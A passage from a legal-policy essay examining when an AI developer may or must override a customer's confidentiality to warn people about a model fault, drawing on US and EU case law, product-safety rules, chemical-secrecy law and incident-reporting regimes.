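No one alleged dishonesty, and the loss was purely financial. An independent contractor had drilled the well, and the group described its trespass as innocent. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. It accepted that the promise of secrecy was proper when the parties made it. But courts do not enforce a contract made to wrong a third person, and once Sperry-Sun had its results, silence would have had the same effect. If the parties had foreseen this and agreed to stay silent anyway, their agreement would have been unenforceable from the start.

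The court also relied on Oklahoma's statutes, which gave natural gas to the owner of the land above it and made anyone who took too much liable for damages and daily penalties. Enforcing the contract would have helped Lachman's group take gas that was not theirs. An innocent trespass could also become a crime if the group learned of it and kept pumping. The judges did not want to make a company in Sperry-Sun's position choose between breaking its contract in the hope that somebody would later prove a crime and keeping its promise while a possible crime went unnoticed.

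*Lachman* nearly reverses Warrington's example of the agent and the trespass. Its reasoning applies to companies as well as employees and does not require fraud or physical danger. Suppose a developer discovers from a customer's logs that a billing assistant has been overcharging thousands of people through an honest mistake. The customer learns of the mistake but leaves the assistant running. The developer would have a strong argument for telling the people being overcharged, because its silence would help the customer keep their money.

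The judgment gives less support to a developer that wants to make a general announcement. Sperry-Sun's employees told only the people who were losing their oil and gas, and the court spoke of refusing to enforce "all of the silence", which suggests that the rest of the promise survived. The group had also had a chance to correct the problem or release Sperry-Sun from its promise, and had done neither. By contrast, a clinic that stops using a faulty chatbot the same afternoon isn't taking anything from anybody, and the fault may be the developer's. The developer could still argue that silence about the model injures patients elsewhere, but it would have to extend *Lachman* from a customer's continuing wrong to a hazard in its own product. Later courts quoted in vLex's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* have cited the case in disputes about hiding illegality, a narrower idea than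 preventing harm.

### Florida's public hazards

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act voids some promises of secrecy. The state passed it in 1990, amid national concern that settlements and sealed court files were hiding dangerous products. The table applies the Act's main provisions, as given in the Florida Senate's *Sunshine in litigation; concealment of public hazards prohibited* (2015), to the clinic's chatbot.

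| Subsection | Rule | Effect on a dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A public hazard is a device, product, procedure, person or similar thing that "has caused and is likely to cause injury" | The faulty version qualifies once it has injured a patient and is likely to injure another |
| 3 | Courts may not issue orders that conceal a hazard or information that would help people protect themselves | A judge could not seal the evidence of the fault in a family's lawsuit |
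| 4 | Any part of a contract that conceals a hazard, or such information, is void | The clinic could not enforce secrecy for the parts of its logs that reveal the fault |
| 5 | Trade secrets that are not pertinent to a hazard keep their normal protection | The clinic's unrelated software design stays secret |
| 6 | Any substantially affected person, including the news media, may challenge an order or contract | A patient at another clinic could ask a court to declare the clause void |
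| 7 | If a party shows good cause to resist disclosure, a judge examines the material in private and releases only what is necessary or useful to the public | The judge could release the dosing errors and withhold prices |

The remaining subsections mainly concern settlements with public bodies. The fourth subsection matters most to a developer, because it applies even to contracts unconnected to a lawsuit and regardless of who discloses the information. It covers advice about protection as well as the hazard itself, so a company that admitted a fault could not rely on a contract to hide the remedy.

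But the word "and" in the definition means that a hazard must already have hurt someone. The Act would not apply when a developer finds in a confidential test that a model can help make a biological weapon, or when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anybody.

Florida's courts have also excluded financial harm. In the District Court of Appeal's *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit Co* (2000), David Stivers had been an expert witness for consumers who sued over car loans and leases. He settled his own lawsuit against Ford's finance company for $55,000 and promised not to testify against it or discuss it with the media. He kept testifying, and when the company sued, he argued that the Act had voided his promise. The court conceded that the Act does not limit "injury" to bodily harm, whereas comparable rules in Texas and Virginia refer to health, safety or personal injury.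 But it concluded from the legislative history and the ordinary meaning of "hazard" that lawmakers meant tangible dangers to health or safety. In 2009, after Stivers' third appeal, the same court upheld a permanent injunction barring him from testifying in the company's cases.

On that reading, a bank's agent that sends $40 million of customers' money to the wrong accounts is not a public hazard, however many people it ruins. In *Lachman*, by contrast, financial loss was enough to defeat a promise of secrecy. The two are compatible because Florida's definition limits only the Act. But a Florida judge who had just found that the legislature left out financial harm might hesitate to protect the same disclosure on general public policy grounds.

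The appeals courts have also been strict about procedure. After a young man died in a Ford Explorer, a trial judge declared various models of the car to be public hazards. The judge had declined to hear Ford's witnesses, according to *Time For A Legislative Overhaul Of The Sunshine In Litigation Act*, a critique of the Act by the law firm Carlton Fields. The Florida District Court of Appeal threw out the order in *Ford Motor Co. v. Hall-Edwards* (2009). Ford had not asked the judge to keep anything confidential, and the appeals court thought the Act existed to stop companies from concealing specific information, so lawyers could not use it simply to attach a damaging label to a product. In other cases, the courts required judges to hold a hearing before ordering secrecy. A judge may therefore have to decide whether a product is dangerous before the trial on that question begins.

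Carlton Fields also objects that the definition doesn't require a product to be defective. Toothpicks and high-heeled shoes could count as public hazards, because they have injured people and will injure more. So could every widely used chatbot, since any model that answers millions of medical questions will sometimes contribute to an injury. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but in practice the Act matters only when somebody is concealing something useful, and the danger of toothpicks is already well known. The harder cases are those where people know about a type of fault but not how often it occurs, because that is secret. Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, for example, but a clinic may not know that one model gets children's doses wrong ten times as often as another.

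The Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011) found that lawyers seldom invoked the Act. They used it mostly in cases about products, especially cars, and rarely applied it to private agreements. Some product-liability lawyers said it worked well for those who knew it. No court had found it unconstitutional, although critics argued that it was too vague and that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets without compensation took private property. In 1992, a federal judge held that the Act was procedural and did not apply in federal court, where disputes between companies from different states often end up. A developer in California would also have to persuade a court that Florida's law governed its contract.

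So two decades of practice offer little evidence about how the Act affects ordinary commercial secrecy. The review mentions similar measures in Virginia, Arkansas, Washington and Texas, and a federal bill that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass. There are also more specialized rules, such as the federal ban on gag clauses for certified health-record software.

### European exceptions

The EU's trade-secrets directive protects some disclosures that don't reveal misconduct. Under Article 5, courts must also dismiss a trade-secret claim if the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression and information, if workers made it to their representatives for a legitimate purpose, or if it protected a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognizes. Only the provision about workers depends on who makes the disclosure. A developer that reveals a clinic's innocent mistake could not easily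 rely on the misconduct exception, but it could argue that protecting patients is a legitimate interest. That argument is plausible but could fail, because the directive does not define such interests.

Article 1 preserves legal duties to disclose, freedom of expression, and laws that allow public authorities to release information businesses have submitted to them. A developer that reports a customer's secret to a regulator therefore cannot promise that the regulator will keep it secret.

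A European court has also weighed the confidentiality of clients against the public interest. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two accompanying letters, which a French television program used in a report on the companies' tax arrangements. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by twelve votes to five that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It used six criteria, which it had developed in an earlier case:

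- whether Halet had another effective way to raise the matter
- whether the information was authentic
- whether he acted in good faith
- how strong the public interest in the information was
- how much harm the disclosure did
- how severe the penalty was

The tax arrangements in Halet's documents were legal. The Grand Chamber held that information can be of public interest if it concerns illegal acts, legal but reprehensible acts, or a matter that provokes serious public debate, and that the case for disclosure normally weakens in that order. It also criticized the Luxembourg courts for considering only the harm to PwC, and not the harm to PwC's clients or to the public's interest in professional secrecy. Even after counting those harms, it found that the public interest in the tax documents was stronger.

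The criteria fit an AI company's files fairly well. A customer's prompts, like a client's tax return, belong to a business that may have had no dispute with the person who leaked them, so a court should count that business's loss separately from the AI company's. *Halet* concerned a criminal conviction, but someone sued for damages can make a similar argument because a court order to pay also restricts expression. The amount ordered and the reason for it would affect the result.

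### A company that breaks its own promise

Most of these rules were developed for employees and the press. Whistleblower statutes add their own protections because an employee who reports a danger may lose a job and a career. The European Court of Human Rights gave Halet special protection partly because a worker is in a weak position against an employer. A developer is seldom in such a weak position, since it often writes the contract itself and has lawyers who could have added an exception for safety. A judge may not be very sympathetic when it later asks to be released from its own standard terms.

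The reasoning in *Lion* and *Lachman*, however, depends mainly on the people whom silence would hurt. A patient who receives the wrong dose suffers the same harm even if the company that kept quiet was large and had good lawyers. If a court refused the exception to every company, it would punish the developer for careless drafting in a way that harms people who had no say in the contract.

In at least one English case, an organization relied on the exception despite its own written promises. In *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* (Court of Appeal, 2001), the Mayor and Transport for London wanted to publish a consultants' report that criticized plans to bring private companies into the Underground. The report drew on confidential information about the companies' bids, which Transport for London had agreed in writing to hold in the strictest confidence. A judge allowed Transport for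 London to publish a version that left out the bidders' secrets and all but one of the report's sixteen appendices. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision, and one of its judges called the ruling a modest extension of the law. A developer could cite the case to show that an express promise doesn't automatically override the public interest in disclosure. But both sides were public bodies in a dispute about public money, and a private company with products to sell would find it harder to claim to represent the public.

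A developer's motives complicate disclosure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice partly because of the model and partly because of the clinic's instructions. The developer could publish the instructions in the name of safety and leave readers to conclude that the clinic was to blame. In *Lion*, Stephenson thought the press could publish regardless of an informer's motive, which makes sense if the information is accurate and people need it. In *Halet*, good faith is one of the criteria. When a company profits from what it discloses, it is probably better to look closely at what it chose to include. A warning that describes the model's share of the fault as fully as the clinic's is easier to defend than one that describes only the clinic's.

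Unlike Halet and Lion's former employees, the developer can often withdraw a faulty version of its model or suspend a deployer that uses it dangerously. If that removes the danger completely, the case for publishing a customer's secret is much weaker, but often some danger remains. For example, parents need to know if their child received the wrong dose last month, because the child may still need treatment. And if the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back, so a warning may be its only remedy.

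A court's decision would therefore probably depend heavily on how the clinic behaved, what the developer disclosed, and to whom. The developer has its best chance if the clinic knows that the chatbot is injuring patients and refuses to act, and the developer tells those patients or a health authority. It has a reasonable chance if the clinic is innocent and the developer warns other clinics about the fault without identifying the first one. The first clinic would also have little loss to claim damages for. If the developer publishes the clinic's complete logs on its own website, it is likely to lose even though the fault is real, because almost nothing in them would help patients elsewhere.

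The exceptions give the least help with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone and do not involve misconduct. Suppose an outside evaluator's confidential test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon. Florida's Act requires an injury, and *Lachman* concerned a wrong that was already happening, so neither would protect a developer that revealed the evaluator's test. *Lion* would support the developer best, because the court in that case accepted a serious risk without proof of harm. But the developer may not need an exception, because it can publish what its own model can do, without the test questions, once the evaluator agrees or independent tests confirm the result.

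## When a developer must warn people beyond its customer

A developer with a legal duty to warn is in a stronger position than one with only permission, because the standard contracts let it disclose what the law requires. Apart from the statutes on incident reports, the main source of such a duty is the law on dangerous products. Judges developed much of it for goods that pass through several companies, such as chemicals and machine parts, and they have often had to decide whether a supplier must also warn its customer's customers. A developer that sells to a clinic raises the same problem, because the developer doesn't know the patients and the clinic may not understand the model.

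### When warning the deployer is enough

American judges often start from the Restatements, summaries of case law that the American Law Institute publishes and that state courts may adopt. Under Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a supplier of dangerous goods must take reasonable care to inform the people who will use them. According to a comment on that section, warning the buyer is enough only if the supplier can reasonably expect the warning to reach "those whose safety depends on their having it".

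The Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) applied this comment to asbestos. William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled cement pipe between 1969 and 1979 and learned in 2011 that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The pipe came from Johns-Manville and contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, which Special Electric had supplied. A jury assigned 49 percent of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18 percent to Special Electric. The trial judge set aside the verdict against Special Electric, but the higher courts held that he was wrong.

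Under *Webb*, a supplier that relies on its buyer to warn others must prove that it either warned the buyer adequately or knew the buyer was expert enough to be aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to give the warning.

Special Electric had trouble showing either. Johns-Manville was the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products and had its own research department, but no evidence showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was than other asbestos. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody, and a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

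A hospital that uses AI is in a similar position to Johns-Manville. The hospital knows that chatbots make mistakes, but not that one version of a model confuses milligrams with micrograms. A line in the developer's terms saying that answers may be inaccurate probably doesn't count as a warning about that fault. If the developer also advertised the new version as better at medicine, it has made the same mistake as the salesperson.

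Whether a developer can reasonably rely on the deployer to warn people depends partly on how severe the danger is and partly on the deployer itself. The Supreme Court of California said that a supplier of an extremely dangerous material may need to ask how the buyer warns its own customers. A supplier can normally assume that other companies will do their legal duty, but it can't ignore facts suggesting that a warning won't reach the people at risk. The court noted that a manufacturer may have an incentive to withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive. A developer may have better evidence than most suppliers of what its customer has done. If it warns a clinic on Monday and the clinic's software is still sending dosing questions to the faulty version on Friday, the developer has good reason to doubt that anyone has told the patients.

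The other consideration is whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself. The court cited a case about ski bindings that did not release properly with certain untreated boots. The manufacturer had told the rental shop how to recognize and treat the boots, and that was enough because the manufacturer had no effective way to reach the skiers. The majority in *Webb* thought suppliers of raw materials were often in a similar position, since a label on a bulk container rarely reaches the person who buys the finished product. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, who dissented in part, replied that information technology might now let suppliers find and warn the people at risk.

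Her point is much stronger for AI. A developer may not know any patient's name, but if it runs the model on its own servers, it produces the answers patients receive. It could make the faulty version decline dosing questions and tell people to ask a pharmacist. That warning would reach people when they asked about a dose, without revealing anything about the clinic. It wouldn't always work, because some deployers' software extracts a number from the answer and discards the rest. It also wouldn't help a parent who received a wrong dose last week and hasn't used the chatbot since.

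The developer isn't responsible for everything that customers build on its model. Under the component-parts rule, which *Webb* also describes, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took part in the integration that caused the defect. If the wrong doses come from an outdated drug table that the clinic attached, the clinic is responsible, unless the developer's engineers helped to attach it. The rule exists because a supplier can't reasonably follow every product its components end up in, but it doesn't protect a developer whose model is itself faulty.

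It is harder to say whether this duty overrides a promise of secrecy. If the developer can meet its duty by warning the clinic, the law doesn't require it to tell the patients. The law may require that once relying on the clinic is no longer reasonable, but a jury typically decides when that happened, long after somebody has been hurt. A developer that warns patients early therefore can't be sure that the contract's exception for legally required disclosures will protect it. Still, the patients never agreed to the secrecy clause, and the clause would do little to protect a developer that let a child be injured. When the clinic has plainly failed to act, the developer is better off risking a dispute with the clinic than leaving the patients unwarned.

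### Warnings after the sale

Many faults come to light only after a product is on the market. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability addresses the duty to warn about them. Its drafters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, knew that manufacturers feared this duty because goods can stay in use for decades. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes them calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". Section 10 therefore requires a warning only if all four of its conditions are met. The table applies these conditions to a model that a developer runs on its own servers.

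| Condition | A model with a dosing fault |
|---|---|
| The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk of harm | Often met, because tests, complaints or logs reveal the fault |
| The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk | Met for deployers, which have accounts; doubtful for patients |
| The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it | Met for deployers, which can switch versions; possible for patients through the model's answers or a public notice |
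| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Met for a message to deployers, which costs little; a public warning needs a graver or better-established risk |

The second condition is the main obstacle to a duty to warn patients, because a developer may see in its logs that somebody received ten times the right dose without knowing who it was. But the condition concerns "those to whom a warning might be provided", who need not be the end users. The developer can identify every deployer that uses the faulty version, so it should warn all of them, including those that have never complained. An injured patient could also argue that people can be identified without their names. For example, parents who have asked a particular app for a dose since March are a definite group, and the app can reach them. This reading seems sensible, though a court might think it stretches the wording.

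The first condition is easier to meet for a failure than for misuse. A developer can detect a wrong dose just by checking the arithmetic, but to predict violence it must work out what a person intends from what he types. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning. Misuse becomes more like a failure when the same trick gets past the model's safeguards in hundreds of accounts, because the developer then knows about a weakness in its own product without having to guess anyone's intentions.

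It is also unclear when a hosted model has been "sold". A tractor leaves the factory once, but the developer of a hosted model supplies it again with every answer. An injured patient could argue that the ordinary duty to warn of known dangers applied when the model gave the wrong answer, so section 10 isn't needed. Section 10 matters more for models that people have downloaded. The developer may not know who has them, so a public notice may be the only warning it can give.

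States also disagree about the duty. In an Iowa case summarized in LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the court adopted section 10 and held that jurors must be told its specific factors, because a general instruction about reasonableness doesn't explain the burdens a manufacturer faces after a sale. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to ask the parties to argue whether New Hampshire would recognize a continuing duty to warn at all.

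### Whether an AI system is a product

The Restatement's rules on products liability help an injured person only if the AI system is a product. If it is a service, the person usually has to rely on ordinary negligence. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), classifying a chatbot as a product means that a well-developed body of law applies, including claims for missing or ineffective warnings.

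The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, held that the app was a product for the product-liability claims and let most of the lawsuit proceed. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so other courts are free to disagree.

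Cases about social media show how courts might decide whether an AI system is a product. The National Law Review notes that in 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge refused to classify whole platforms and asked whether each challenged feature was a product. The federal judge's approach suits AI better, since a dosing calculator inside a chatbot looks much more like a product than an open-ended conversation does.

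OpenAI is facing many similar lawsuits. In February, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated a group of them, twelve according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, but the plaintiffs in one of the cases, *Raine*, argue that it is, and that it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In April, a federal judge let another suit continue over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling was about overlap with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits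 by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

These cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they will do less to clarify the role of deployers. The makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI offer their apps directly to the public, so there is no separate deployer they might have relied on to warn users.

### European duties to warn consumers

European law is clearer on both points. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, applies to consumer products, and a company that markets a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, inform consumers and notify the authorities. It must directly contact the affected consumers it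 can identify, using any customer data it collects. If it can't reach them all, it must also publish a warning through channels such as its website and social media.

The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that these rules cover chatbots and that the relevant dangers include harm to mental health. A chatbot that gives dosing advice may count as a medical device, in which case more specific EU rules largely apply instead. The Regulation is therefore a better fit for a homework helper or a companion app.

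The deployer whose name is on such an app has the duty to warn consumers. The developer has the same duty for a chatbot it sells under its own name, but probably not for a model it only supplies as a component. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to keep other companies in the supply chain informed of safety issues. A deployer that finds a fault in the model may therefore have to tell the developer, and a secrecy clause would be unlikely to excuse it from doing so.

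The 2001 directive that the Regulation replaced required officials to keep professional secrets, except for information about a product's safety properties that the public needed for its protection. The Regulation doesn't repeat that exception. It provides that the public should generally have access to what authorities know about measures against risky products, and in particular to the product's identity, the nature of the risk and the action taken. Officials must protect other information they obtain, but professional secrecy can't stop relevant information from reaching the authorities. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, authorities should protect professional secrets in a way that still lets safety measures work.

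These provisions govern what authorities publish, so they don't authorize a developer to publish its customer's secrets. But under them, a deployer can't expect an authority to hide that its app is dangerous.

### Evidence after an injury

The EU has also rewritten its law on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, however customers receive or use them. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Many summaries still give the original date, December 9, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it.

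The directive creates no separate duty to warn, but it increases the liability a developer risks by staying silent. If a faulty model makes a deployer's product defective, an injured person can generally claim against the developer as well as the deployer, and no contract between the companies can limit that claim. A developer that controls the software's updates can't avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after release, but it can by proving that the defect came from the design of the deployer's product. A developer in court would therefore have a strong reason to produce the deployer's confidential instructions to the model.

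Someone who presents a plausible claim can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider the confidentiality interests of everyone concerned, including companies outside the lawsuit. It can also order measures to protect trade secrets during and after the case. But if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A developer that withholds a clinic's logs because they are confidential could therefore lose the case.

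This helps the person who sues but does little for other patients, because the court may keep the evidence confidential and the lawsuit begins only after an injury. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, and harm to private property or data. If a bank's AI agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer would have to rely on other law.

### When the model inside a product is secret

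People can't act on a warning about a model if they don't know they are using it. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a programmer found Kimi's name in the software's network traffic, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi after users pressed for an explanation, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor later described the training method in a paper.

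The argument was about candor, not a dangerous fault. Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons to keep the name of a base model secret. Rivals who learn it know where to start, and customers may ask why they are paying extra for something they could get elsewhere. But the name may not qualify as a trade secret if a stranger can discover it in an afternoon.

Suppose a company sells families a medication app that it says runs on its own AI. The AI is a large developer's model under another name, and the developer has promised not to reveal this. The developer discovers that the model miscalculates children's doses. It can publish a warning about its own model without breaking its promise, and other deployers will know whether they use the affected version. But parents who use the app will think the warning doesn't apply to them.

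The app company can solve this by warning its own users. It might tell them that the app gave wrong doses for children between March 3 and March 9 and that they should check any dose from that week with a pharmacist. The parents don't need the model's name to do that. Similarly, EU rules require a recall notice to give the product's name and brand, the hazard and what consumers should do, but not the name of a component's supplier. An unfamiliar technical name might even make the warning harder to understand. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, a third of consumers keep using dangerous products after seeing a recall notice, partly because the notices are complicated or play down the risk.

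Sometimes the name does matter to users. A parent who doubts the app's answer may check it with a second app, but if both run on the same model, their agreement doesn't confirm the answer. A parent who stops using the first app may also switch to another with the same fault. Neither problem remains once the developer has withdrawn the faulty version everywhere. But if it can't, because some companies run their own copies, people need to know which products contain it. A hospital that has connected the app to its own systems also needs to know, so it can check whether its other software is affected.

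A regulator can often trace the fault to a developer without making the developer's name public. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, companies must identify, on request, whoever supplied a product's embedded software. The recitals add that authorities should be able to ask a manufacturer which of its other products contain the same risky component. Someone who has been injured may also need the developer's name to sue. Under the new liability directive, the three-year period for bringing a claim doesn't begin until the person knows, or should know, which company is liable. Keeping the name secret could therefore expose the developer to lawsuits for longer, although a separate limit, normally ten years, still applies.

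Naming the base model can also mislead people. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into its own training. That much additional training might remove a fault in the original or introduce a new one, so someone has to test the product itself before telling anyone that it shares the base model's fault.

The hardest case is when an app company has confirmed the fault and still refuses to warn its users. A general notice about the model won't reach the parents, and the developer can no longer reasonably rely on the company to tell them. If the developer can't remove the danger or deliver the warning through the model's answers, it should name the app and say its dosing advice is unsafe. Even then, it can leave out the app company's instructions, prices and software design.

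## When telling fewer people is enough

Naming an app in public warns its users, but it also informs rivals, journalists and anyone who might exploit the fault. A developer should do this only if telling a smaller group would leave people in danger. Lord Denning similarly preferred that people report crimes to the police rather than the press.

### Five possible audiences

The audiences below go from narrowest to widest. The affected businesses are the deployers using the faulty model, including the one whose confidential information revealed the fault.

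| Audience | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Affected businesses | Switch versions, add checks, contact their own users | May stay silent to protect sales |
| Other developers | Look for the same fault in their own models | Compete with the developer and sometimes with its customers |
| A regulator | Compare reports from many companies, order a repair or warn people if the law allows it | May be slow or lack the power |
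| Vetted researchers | Check the developer's account, measure how common the fault is | Can't order anybody to do anything |
| The public | Avoid the product, seek treatment, press for action | Can't keep a secret or repair a model |

A developer should tell the smallest group that can remove the danger. If a trick makes a model reveal bank customers' records, telling the banks may be enough, because they can stop the leak themselves. If tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon, the public can do almost nothing about it, but other developers can test their own models and governments can prepare.

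Two groups may need to know about the same fault. Clinics can stop the wrong doses, but the parents of children who have already received one need to know too. Clinics that kept records of who asked can tell those parents. Otherwise, somebody has to make a public announcement.

The developer can warn more than one audience at once. If children are receiving wrong doses today, it should call the clinics and a health authority in the same hour. The contract still matters when the audience is small, because a developer that shows one clinic's logs to another has disclosed them. But the disclosure does less damage, so a court has less harm to weigh against the benefit of the warning.

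Developers also have a selfish reason to tell only a few people, because they lose no sales over a fault that only a few engineers know about. A developer's claim that it has told enough people therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if none of those people can check what it told them.

### How American law treats secret chemicals

Chemical makers face a similar conflict, because a doctor may need to know a valuable formula. Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) gives different people different access. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to protect the business secrets it collects from chemical companies, but this protection largely excludes health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. If a study finds that a solvent damages the liver, the EPA can't refuse a public-records request for the study on the grounds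 that it is confidential business information. It can still withhold the parts that would reveal how the company makes the solvent.

Some people can also see details that remain secret from everybody else.

| Who receives protected details | Conditions | When the company hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| A treating doctor or nurse, or a government health or environmental professional, when there is no emergency | A written statement of need and a signed confidentiality agreement | 15 days before |
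| A doctor, nurse, poison-control agent, public official or first responder in an emergency | Reasonable grounds, such as a suspected emergency or exposure; paperwork only if the company asks, and it may come later | As soon as practicable afterward |
| Anyone, if the EPA decides that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment | The EPA must ignore costs in deciding | 15 days before, or no advance notice if substantial harm is imminent |

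In 2016, Congress expanded the list of people who can get access to confidential business information about chemicals, according to EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018). A doctor who obtains a chemical formula may tell the patient whatever the treatment requires. Other recipients risk up to a year in prison if they knowingly pass the formula to someone who has no right to it.

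Most of this would work for AI. Safety test results for a released model resemble a health study, and an agency could publish them without revealing how the developer trained the model. A hospital treating a child after a wrong dose is like the emergency doctor, because it needs the chatbot's transcript immediately and can sign a confidentiality agreement later.

The Act's system for identifying secret chemicals could also help with secret base models. The EPA gives each secret chemical a unique identifier and attaches it to the public information about that chemical, so people can connect the findings without learning the chemical's name. An app could carry a similar code for its base model. A parent who checks one app's answer against another's could then see whether both run on the same model. But once somebody identifies the model in one app, people could tell that every other app with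 the same code uses it too.

The EPA can limit who sees the information because it already has it. No American agency has comparable records of AI faults, and the new reporting laws will supply only a few.

### What happens to AI incident reports

Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to officials and mostly stay with them. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the law exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, along with developers' reports on the risks of using their models internally and employees' whistleblower reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

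That list leaves out the model's deployers, other developers and the public. The exemption stops a journalist from demanding a report, but nothing in the section expressly forbids the office from issuing its own warning. Still, a cautious official might well read the list of recipients as complete.

From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. It may help legislators see trends, but it is too slow to serve as a warning, because an incident from February might not appear until the following January.

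In the EU, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive, except where the trade-secrets directive allows disclosure. As in California, a deployer has no general right to see another company's report.

### Sharing among developers

Developers have built their own channel for sharing safety information, an industry-supported nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its later *Progress Update* describe as exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards);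 attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons. The members have since exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

This kind of sharing suits the weapons finding and the trick that unlocks bank records, but it suits the dosing fault less well because the published examples concern attackers and extreme capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

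Other developers may be a worse audience for a customer's secrets than the public. A company that makes office software might not mind if a patient group read its instructions to the model, but it would mind a great deal if Microsoft or Google did. A developer should therefore remove its customers' material before telling rivals about a fault, even if it tells only a few of them.

### The aviation system

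The best case for confidential reporting comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

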